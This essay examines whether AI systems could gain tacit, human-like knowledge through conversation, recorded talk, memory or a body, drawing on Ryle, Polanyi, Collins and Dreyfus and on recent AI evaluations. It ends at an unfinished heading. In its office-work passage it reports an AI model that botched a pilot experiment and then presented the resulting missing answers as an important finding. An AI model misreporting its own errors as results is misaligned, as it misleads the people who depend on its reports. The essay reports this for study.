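# Whether embodied AI systems could learn human-like knowledge from direct interaction with people and from online human conversation

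## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People learn much of what they can do from other people, by working beside them, talking with them, watching them and taking their corrections. Today's AI systems start by learning from enormous amounts of text, images and video. Philosophers, sociologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such systems could gain comparable knowledge by talking with their users, learning from recorded human conversation, or working among people in robot bodies.

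Knowing how to calm an upset customer is an example of the knowledge at issue. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 people who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. A session lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong. Suppose a customer cannot log in. A good support worker suspects the caps lock key, but also sees that pointing this out may make the customer feel foolish, so he adds that he always forgets to check it too. Managers gave each worker weekly feedback, sometimes on how to handle frustrated customers. Workers presumably learned the rest from earlier jobs and years of minor conflicts with other people, and very little of it would be in a manual.

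The company did keep the chats, though, which makes the job unusual. Helping in someone else's kitchen also takes judgement, such as knowing when to offer, which knife not to use, and when the cook would rather be alone, but hardly anyone records those interactions.

The question has three parts, and their answers can differ. The first is how much human competence comes from interaction. The second is whether that interaction leaves a record, or at least passes through conversation, so that a machine could encounter it. The third is whether a learning algorithm could then extract the competence from it. Problems with the second and third parts have different remedies. Cameras and robots might help if everyday interaction, such as what happens in a kitchen, has gone unrecorded. But more footage of the same kind may do little if the algorithm cannot extract the skill from the recordings.

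### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that no amount of the first adds up to the second. A clever chess player could tell a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent could recite them all on demand and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Telling him when each maxim applies would not be enough, because he could apply that information cleverly or stupidly too. He would need further information about how to apply it, and so on without end, so at some point a person just has to be able to do the thing. Ryle says the same of making jokes, cooking omelettes and behaving at funerals. On his account, people extract the rules from a practice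 that already works.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that a person can use it but cannot fully put it into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cycling. A rider keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of how he does it. Polanyi argues that this is because a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up. Turning to look at the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Perception works similarly. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks, but they learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, with a teacher.

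One of Polanyi's examples is directly relevant to machines that learn from recordings. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when he saw photographs of Gold, a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only from a film of Gold walking. Fuchs probably could not have said what the film showed that the photographs didn't. The right kind of recording may therefore contain knowledge that nobody has written down.

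In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but someone is keeping it secret or an expert does not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Collins found a lot of this among scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Riders cannot explain how they do it, but science in principle can. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living there. It includes how a language is used, how cyclists and drivers deal with each other in traffic, and what counts as rude. Collins thinks nobody can make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that some future genius may prove him wrong.

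The three kinds usually occur together, which is partly why it took so long to distinguish them. In someone else's kitchen, knowing where the colander is kept is relational, knowing how to chop an onion quickly is somatic, and knowing whether a guest should insist on washing up is collective. Collins uses the example of a master baker. He argues that machines can do much of the baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

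Nobody can write down tacit knowledge for a machine, so a machine whose programmer has to type in the rules cannot have it, but one that learns from examples might. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in the first draft of *Generative AI at Work*, point out that a language model asked for an email refusing someone a pay rise will produce a suitably professional one, although no programmer told it what tone to take. People who could not state the rules of tact still wrote tactful emails, and those emails contain the pattern. Learning from examples therefore avoids Ryle's regress, or at least the version that applies to rule-books. It remains unclear how much of each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge is present in the examples that a machine actually gets.

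### Four sources of experience

Those examples can come from four places, which discussions of AI often run together:

- Books and articles. Their authors write for strangers and leave out whatever they expect any reader to know.
- Recorded conversation between people, such as forum threads, transcripts and the support chats. Here people correct, tease and misunderstand one another, but the system that learns from the record had no part in the exchange.
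- The system's own conversations with people. It can ask something, get it wrong and receive an answer to its own mistake.
- Observation and action through cameras and a body. These are already two different things, since a video of somebody carrying a full pot across a kitchen does not show how heavy the pot felt.

An experiment at Stanford University shows what the third source can add. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) reports that the researchers compared ordinary training to locking the system in a room with a stack of books. They built software that looked at pictures on a photo-sharing platform and, over eight months, asked some 236,000 users about them. A blunt question such as "What type of animal is that?" could draw a sarcastic reply or silence, while "Is that a dog I see?" was more likely to get the useful answer that it was a deer. The software adjusted its questions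 to the ones people would answer and periodically retrained itself on what it had gathered. By the end, it had more than doubled its ability to recognise new things in the pictures.

The correction about the deer was a reply to the software's own guess, so no existing archive could have contained it. Still, the software mostly learned names for things in photographs. It also learned something about which questions strangers will tolerate, but that is only a small part of social knowledge.

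### How training works

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. GPT-3, the language model underneath the support company's software, had 175 billion weights. Whatever a model has learned in training is stored in its weights. When the model makes an error in training, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

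Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a passage from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in future. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Learning something about anger helps the model predict how people reply to an angry message. But the model is always trained to predict what somebody wrote, whether or not it was a good thing to write.

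In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make it more likely to do what a person did in a given situation. For language models, the closest equivalent is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For robots, the example is often a person's movements. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score can come from people who say which of several answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Imitation learning requires someone to have already done the task well. Reinforcement learning can work without such an example, but it needs a way to tell good results from bad, which is much easier to find for arithmetic than for behaviour at a funeral.

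The support company's software went through all of this roughly in order. It began as GPT-3, which was already pretrained. Its makers trained it further on the company's chats, labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. They then used human preferences to favour empathetic, professional replies. The finished tool monitored live chats and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

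Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30 percent, while the best gained very little. Workers with two months in the job and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months and no tool. When the tool went down, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived, so they had evidently learned from some of its suggestions.

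This is decent evidence that an algorithm extracted part of what good support workers do, including things the workers might not have been able to explain. The pattern of gains fits the idea that the tool passed the best workers' habits on to everyone else. But the evidence is indirect, because the software never had to do the whole job. A person read every suggestion and decided whether it suited the customer. The tool also supplied links to technical documents, which must account for some of the improvement, and it offered nothing on topics where it had too little data.

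### Keeping notes and changing weights

Once a model is in deployment, meaning that real people are using it, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains an update. A chatbot can still use information from a person's past chats, because the system can pass it to the model along with a new question without changing the weights. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a person once mentions liking Thai food and later asks ChatGPT what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the remark into account. OpenAI likens the early version of this memory feature to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Since April 2025, the system has also compiled notes in the background from earlier chats.

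A saved note about Thai food affects one user, but a change to the weights affects every user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a single set of weights serves millions of users and has no means of telling them apart. Changing the weights may also disrupt the model's other abilities. The same conversation can lead to both a saved note and a change to the weights. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

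Note-keeping should count as a form of learning. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave AI agents an external memory for verdicts on their work and corrections to it, without changing the models' weights. One model, Mistral Large, succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed library of documents to consult, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a well-managed memory could let agents keep learning in deployment without constant retraining, but warns that a growing memory can fill up with irrelevant or misleading entries.

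Ryle's chess player is a reason for some caution, because most notes are sentences, and an agent with a long file of them resembles the opponent with his list of maxims. How well the agent applies them depends on skill already in its weights. Notes may be enough for preferences, facts and much relational knowledge. It is less clear that they could convey a community's sense of what is rude, although a note can also preserve a whole worked example, and people learn manners from examples too.

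### What "human-like" could mean

The word "human-like" can refer to performance, to understanding or to the way of learning. Performance is the easiest to test, for example by checking whether customers calm down as often as they do with a person and whether their problems get solved. Understanding is harder to define. Ryle contrasts a circus seal drilled to do tricks with a recruit learning to read maps, who comes to judge his own performance and learns what a mistake is and how to correct it. This contrast suggests some tests of understanding. Collins sets a condition that passing a test of skill could not satisfy by itself. He says that machines can do things, but that people should not speak of them as knowing, because machines do not share our social and intentional life.

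How a system learns is also a separate question. A new support worker improves through weekly talks with a manager and a few months of customer chats, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before any customer used it. A system could match a person's performance by learning in a way no person could, or it could learn much as a child does and still do the job fairly badly. Experiments nearly always measure performance, so any conclusions about understanding have to be inferred.

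There are three competing views on this. The first, which Collins defends, is that human competence depends on sharing in a community's life, so a system that doesn't share in it will lack the members' judgement. The second is that conversation and written records convey most of this competence, because people talk and write about nearly everything they do, and a newcomer can learn a great deal about a practice from its practitioners' talk alone. The third, which goes back at least to Alan Turing's proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it, is that machines need experience of their own and must learn from what happens when they act.

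## The case that human competence depends on a shared life

Collins and the philosophers he draws on seldom set out their case in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Most of what makes a person competent is tacit.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge by taking part in a practice with others who already have it.
3. Records hold what competent people have produced, such as the finished email or the published paper, and leave out the judgement that went into it.
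4. So a system that learns only from records will lack most of what makes people competent.

Ryle's regress supports the idea that competence is largely tacit. The idea that people acquire tacit knowledge by taking part rests on observations of how children, apprentices and new colleagues learn. Even if both ideas are true, people might get their tacit knowledge from one another and still leave enough traces of it in records for a machine to recover, as the customer-support software apparently did from old chats. Collins therefore has to show that records omit something that learners need and cannot reconstruct, and his best-known evidence for this comes from a laser.

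### What the laser builders could not get from published papers

The transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser, produces pulses of infrared light by sending a high-voltage discharge across a tube of gas. A Canadian laboratory announced a working one in 1970, and several British laboratories set out to copy it. Collins visited them and traced who had learned what from whom. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had had personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Talking to a go-between who had not built one was not enough, and some teams failed even after contact with a helpful and successful builder.

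Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one thing that builders learned through contact with a successful group. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser did not work because it needed a very sudden change. A builder who had spent time with a successful group would probably copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. He did not have to know why this helped, and physicists explained the difference in terms of inductance only later.

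A small piece of unwritten knowledge can therefore be indispensable even when most of what a builder needs is written down. One bad lead is enough to make a laser fail, so a builder could have read nine-tenths of what he needed and still have built a laser that didn't work. In Collins's terms, the position of the capacitor was only relational tacit knowledge, so somebody could have written it down. A decent photograph would have shown it, although a reader would have had no particular reason to look.

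Collins and Thorne accept that any single item of this kind can become explicit, but they reply that research keeps producing new ones, which circulate in speech first and reach print later, if at all. This argument about delay implies that a system trained on publications will be weakest on the newest practices and much better on matters settled for years.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, thought that records leave out the bodily coping with situations on which skill rests. People in conversation, for example, adjust how far apart they stand without deciding to, and few could say what the right distance is. According to Dreyfus, a skilled person, who has a body and something to lose, experiences the whole situation as requiring a particular response, and does not look it up in an inner description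 of the world.

With his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), he divided the learning of a skill into five stages. Driving is one of their examples:

- A novice follows rules that apply regardless of the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
- An advanced beginner also uses cues that he has met in practice and that nobody can define for him, such as the sound of the engine.
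- A competent driver faces too many cues to handle, so he chooses a goal and attends to what bears on it. Because the choice was his, he starts to care how it turns out.
- A proficient driver sees straight away that he is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to work out what to do about it.
- An expert feels that he is going too fast and his foot comes off the accelerator.

On this account, a learner who did not mind crashing would never get much past competence. A machine that has read a million accident reports still has nothing at stake, and it lacks a human body.

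The brothers also reported a small demonstration in which an international chess master played fast games against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. He more than held his own. The demonstration tested only one player. It suggests that strong chess does not need much conscious calculation, but it is little evidence that strong chess needs a body.

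Chess also caused Dreyfus the most trouble. Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. He thought grandmasters took in the board as a whole, while programs had to search a tree of possible moves that grows far too fast to search completely. But to beat a grandmaster, a program needed only to search a little further than the programs of his day and have some way to estimate the strength of a position. Neural networks later reached a far higher standard by playing millions of games against themselves. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he looks, given what anyone knew at the time. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he could infer very little from that about what a machine would need to win.

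Dreyfus's description of expertise has held up better than his prediction. A network that has played millions of chess games responds to positions without having been given tactical maxims, so it is closer to his expert than to his novice. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike driving in traffic or helping in a kitchen. Collins doubts that the body matters as much as Dreyfus thought, because he believes people can acquire a practice's judgement by talking with its practitioners. He calls this interactional expertise.

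### Why learning from the internet is not socialisation

Collins argues that machines lack a place in a community. He accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older AI programs did, because they learn from people's language itself, whereas the older programs used hand-written rules that went out of date as society changed. But he objects to where this learning starts.

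He divides human socialisation into three stages. At home, a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral concepts. At school, she learns to write and encounters her first technical ideas. In higher education or an apprenticeship, she picks up the language and skills of a specialism. A language model skips the home stage and starts most of the way through the school stage, with the internet as its only source.

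Collins speculates that a shared life matters even if a model is fluent, because learning what truth is requires stability. A parent always calls a rattle a rattle. If the name changed daily, the child would never learn to name things, and might never form the idea of a stable world that statements can be true of. Families can provide this stability because they are small and limit what the child encounters, and research groups protect their shared assumptions in much the same way. On the internet, Collins writes, "there is no stability, no constancy and no truth". People with outlying opinions are often the most active writers, and their views appear beside accepted ones. A model can learn fluent English from the internet because nearly everyone there writes fluently, but they agree much less about the facts. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, its answer listed six books. One had a mistaken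 title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

Collins calls the later training on people's ratings retrospective socialisation. He also considers the objection that the real problem is a lack of consciousness. In response, he imagines a newborn who could read and whose only introduction to the world was the whole internet. Collins argues that this child would be conscious but still form no stable picture of the world.

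Nobody knows what such a child would do, so the thought experiment mostly restates his view. He also seems to exaggerate the disorder. People online disagree about vaccines and politics, but they are very consistent about which things they call rattles, and a model trained to predict their words sees a great many of these consistent uses. His argument is stronger for morals and disputed claims, where the number of people who write something is a poor guide to whether a community accepts it. It is also an argument against current training methods rather than machines in general, since he allows that a system able to understand speech and recognise objects well enough might acquire the equivalent of a first socialisation.

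### How physicists set aside a fringe paper

Collins gives an example of how a community decides what to accept. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that their standard instruments could not detect the waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. Its author was a university physics professor, and one respondent called the paper professionally done, with good text and clear figures. The physicists recognised it as fringe work anyway and chose not to study it.

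Collins and Thorne list several reasons why the physicists didn't take the paper seriously. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and he had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper drew on a narrow circle of people who cited one another. The style seemed off, and the paper was typical of attacks on relativity, which physicists had stopped taking seriously long ago. Collins adds that years of training had already directed the physicists' attention elsewhere.

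A computer could check some of this, such as the citations, but Collins and Thorne answer that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much. They add that a purely statistical filter would throw out every radical idea, including the good ones. The physicists knew of this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". When Joe Weber, whom the field respected, claimed that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues did give the idea some attention.

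According to Collins and Thorne, people acquire this sort of judgement almost entirely through social interaction in small groups of experts, and mostly through speech. They count emails and texts as speech if the people have already got to know each other face to face. Language models don't take part in these discussions. The claim is plausible, and Collins has spent 45 years around this field. But the respondents were explaining why they ignored a paper, not how they had learned to recognise one like it, and a physicist could learn that a journal is obscure just by reading the other journals.

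Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any language model, so their study doesn't show whether one would have disregarded it. They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. They tested models on other questions, including whether vaccines cause autism, and every chatbot on their panel rejected that link. They attribute this either to the settled consensus in the written record or to developers having corrected the answer by hand.

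Collins and Thorne's other test used the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. One of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. The contestant picks a box, the host opens a different one to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one-third to two-thirds. In April 2025, they asked 20 chatbots what a contestant should do if the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and all 20 recommended switching. Ten people answered the same question and explained their answers. One wrote that it was "about context", and all ten pointed out that survivors might prefer the goat.

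The contrast is striking but less clear-cut than ten against twenty suggests, because Collins and Thorne left out four other people who replied, one of whom had answered only "yes", as the chatbots did. The chatbots are also long out of date. A bigger problem is that the explanation fits almost any later result. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed it online or developers will have patched the answer. A fairer test would use a puzzle that nobody has discussed, and they report one that ChatGPT passed. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the usual advice even when the boxes had glass doors. Once it could handle the glass doors, Collins invented a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Collins and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

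In June 2026, Collins and Thorne, with Paul Newbury and Rob Evans, published a broader classification of 13 ways language models fail, which they trace mainly to where models get their information. Three concern reflexivity, the ability to assess one's own knowledge before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains two of the main ideas. People acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they don't know. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even when they have no basis for one.

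The classification includes an example of each kind of failure. These examples show that the failures happen, but not how often they happen or whether missing socialisation causes them. A model might answer every question because it never sat in a classroom, or because the people who rated its answers in training preferred a confident guess to admitting ignorance. The second cause would be much easier to fix.

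### How much of competence is "most"?

Nobody has a unit for counting competence, so knowing how to refuse someone a pay rise could count as one item or several hundred. An alternative is to choose a kind of judgement, write down the best criteria anyone can find for it, and test how much of the judgement those criteria reproduce.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this on a large scale. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including whether a conference accepted a paper, whether readers voted for a joke and whether a software project adopted a proposed change. They then tried to predict the judgements in three ways. The first used only checks that a program could run. The second added criteria written in words, such as whether a paper makes the right comparisons, and had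 a language model apply them. The third trained a model directly on the texts and the judgements. If direct training predicts more than the criteria do, the difference is shared judgement that the written criteria don't capture. Because a gap could also appear if the researchers had simply missed some criteria, they generated criteria by four methods and estimated how much any undiscovered ones would add.

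Criteria stated in words captured at least 85 percent of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in peer review and creative writing. The part they missed also tended to grow with the number of people who took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several other explanations, but they do not claim that the missing part is tacit knowledge.

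Taken at face value, these figures count against the claim that most competence is tacit. But a language model had to apply the criteria, and "uses verbal economy" is useful only to a reader who can already recognise economical prose. Ryle would say that the skill had moved from the list to its reader, so the true tacit share could be much larger. That keeps the claim that competence is largely tacit plausible, but it weakens the claim that records leave it out, because the language model got its ability to apply the criteria largely from text. The directly trained model also used recorded texts and verdicts to learn the part that nobody had put into words. The method cannot detect anything that all of these models missed, and it covers only judgements of finished writing, so it gives no estimate for skills used in kitchens.

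Literacy and schooling are the most familiar evidence against the claim that most human competence depends on a shared life. Schools explicitly teach many things that children would not pick up at home, such as long division, and a literate adult can learn tax law or organic chemistry from authors she will never meet. Yet everyone who learns from books could already talk or sign and had years of family life before opening one, and most had a teacher to mark their exercises. Schooling therefore shows how much text can add for a reader with that background, but it is poor evidence about what a reader without any such background could learn.

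The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan came about as close as anyone to learning a discipline from print alone. He taught himself much of his mathematics from a book that listed several thousand results, mostly with little or no proof, and went on to discover extraordinary results of his own. When he came to Cambridge, his collaborator G. H. Hardy found that he had only a hazy idea of what counted as a proof, which mathematicians learn largely from other mathematicians.

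Collins could drop the word "most" and still have an argument if some unrecorded part of a competence is indispensable, just as the position of the capacitor was. He could then conclude only that a learner that relies on records will fail at some tasks, and that we would have to test it to find out which.

### What AI systems now do on professional work

Researchers usually learn to design experiments over years in a research group. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at this skill on eight problems in AI research. The model or expert described each experiment to a separate AI coding agent, which ran it and reported the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the topic beforehand. For each problem, they compared the computing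 time that the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

A system that has never belonged to a research group can therefore outperform people who have, at a task that takes judgement. This is a problem for the view that such judgement comes only from a shared life. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked results, so nobody had to decide what was worth studying. The experts could not touch the code, so they could not use any skill that depends on handling the work themselves. The model also had up to 40 hours of computing time per attempt and could learn from each result,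 so its success may be as much evidence for the value of experience as for the value of reading.

Models do worse when the task is more open. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

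AI models have also struggled with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from her workplace, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

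*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some failures from a round a few weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under test too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

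The chart is close to what Collins would predict, since the model had plenty of the designers' work and did not acquire their judgement. But it is hard to know whether belonging to Epoch would have helped. A good outside designer might have done fine with the same files, in which case the model lacked general design skill rather than a shared life with Epoch's staff. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task in the later round, analysing a data centre. Part of the reason there were no passes is that Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

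In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) come closer to isolating what is missing. They took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. In this they seem much like Ryle's chess player, whose list of maxims did not help him play. However, the criteria came from what each laboratory actually decided, and a sensible scientist might sometimes have chosen differently.

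Unwritten knowledge may also explain a result in Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), *IdeaTaste*. They gave models the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Many researchers in those communities must have known in 2025 what they and their colleagues were working on, which the models could not have read anywhere. This advantage comes from belonging to a field and does not mean the researchers had better judgement.

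In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether models judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Its best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. The researchers at first agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Their agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the judgements they felt sure about. Dropping the doubtful judgements must account for some of the rise. If the discussion accounts for the rest, part of the researchers' shared judgement formed while they were talking, so no earlier record could have contained it.

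## The case that conversation and written records carry most of it

Some of the best evidence that people can gain a competence through talk comes from Collins himself. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) describes interactional expertise as the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to do it. It lies between facts people can state and physical skills, and people acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Managers of large technical projects need it to make sensible decisions about work they couldn't do themselves.

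If Collins is right about this, his claim that people acquire tacit knowledge by taking part in a practice is too strict, because taking part in the conversation may be enough to acquire much of that knowledge.

### How Collins learned to talk physics

In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recounts how he learned about the field, starting with interviews of gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He talked physics over coffee, lunch and dinner. He still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

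Collins tested his understanding with an imitation game, in which someone answers written questions while pretending to belong to a group. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

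He ran a larger test in 2015, after several years of attending about one meeting a year. It had eight questions, each worth up to four marks, for a maximum of 32. He also collected answers from other people for comparison and asked both experts and outsiders to mark them.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists outside the field |
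|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists rated Collins close to the specialists and well above the astronomers from the specialists' own department. The best of the astronomers had relied on seminars, committee papers and popular articles. Years of conversation seem to have helped Collins more than a physics degree and some reading helped the astronomers, although the groups were tiny. The outsiders gave everyone about the same mark, which suggests that people may misjudge a chatbot's expertise in a field they don't know.

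The second test also showed how this expertise fades. When asked what is gained by building a detector underground, Collins gave an answer that was ten years out of date. He thought the main problem was wind, because moving air slightly changes the gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors, and that even a shallow tunnel would help. He was sure enough to think the physicists had got it wrong. But they had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter much more, and avoiding those means digging much deeper.

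Collins thinks a short conversation would have corrected mistakes like this one. He found his knowledge of the people harder to replace. When physicists detected the first gravitational wave in 2015, he saved emails from 45 physicists in the first two days but knew only about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known roughly 40. He often could not tell how seriously to take a message because he did not know who was writing or why. A machine with only those emails would have the same problem. With 20 years of the group's emails, it might work out many of their reputations.

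### Whose body a language depends on

Collins's test leaves open whether a learner needs a human body. He accepts that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, since there would be no talk of backhands if nobody could play tennis. But he rejects the claim that each person who learns the language needs the body that goes with it. Someone who has never held a racket can learn what tennis involves by talking to players.

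Collins makes the same point about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so a lion language would have no word for a chair. Collins replies that the obstacle is that the lion lives among other lions. A cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs, even though it could not sit on one.

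People who lack a particular sense provide a more realistic test. In experiments by Collins's team at Cardiff, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but few sighted people spend much time with blind people. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins on a similar result, in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision.

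The AI researcher Doug Lenat had used a more extreme case against Dreyfus. Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, was blind and severely disabled from birth. She could do very little with her body, yet she spoke fluently, having learned through conversation. Lenat concluded that a computer would not need a human-like body either.

In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debated how much language and expertise depend on the body. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, valued Collins's evidence but thought it understated how much experts rely on their bodies. Collins's example, Madeleine, still had a body with a front and a back. Selinger challenged Collins to explain how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less than he thought, but said that Selinger's argument required only a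 vestige of an ordinary body. He wanted researchers to study whether and how the ability to join a community declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus thought both men had a point, but he still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

Much of Collins's disagreement with Dreyfus is about what counts as "full" understanding. Collins claims that someone who talks fluently about tennis can make practical judgements as good as a player's, though he never claimed that talking teaches anyone to hit the ball. Those judgements can be tested, but nobody has agreed on a test for whatever else full understanding includes.

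### Why Collins does not extend this to language models

Collins does not accept language models as interactional experts, for several reasons, although they appear to be ideal ones because they have no bodies and are trained on an enormous amount of talk.

One worry is that Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved in human bodies along with speech. Cats and dogs raised in talkative families never learn to speak, so immersion only works for the right kind of learner. Collins came to think that he had agreed with Lenat too quickly, because a computer does not start with Madeleine's advantages. The worry was reasonable when no computer could hold a conversation, but language models are now fluent, so they must have at least part of what a learner needs. Collins now says that the power of language removes much of the need for robots.

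Collins's remaining reasons are that he learned physics from speech within a closed group of experts, whereas models learn mostly from writing by anyone. Collins and Thorne think the technology is close to letting a model join a group of physicists and pick up their understanding as Collins did. They say the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins passed the test without one.

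They also think that feeding models speech in bulk would be dangerous, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions and developers could not correct so much speech afterwards. This is an argument for choosing the conversations carefully. It assumes that a machine could learn from them. Collins therefore disagrees with the optimists more about which talk a learner needs, and in what order, than about whether talk can convey judgement.

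### What people born blind know about how things look

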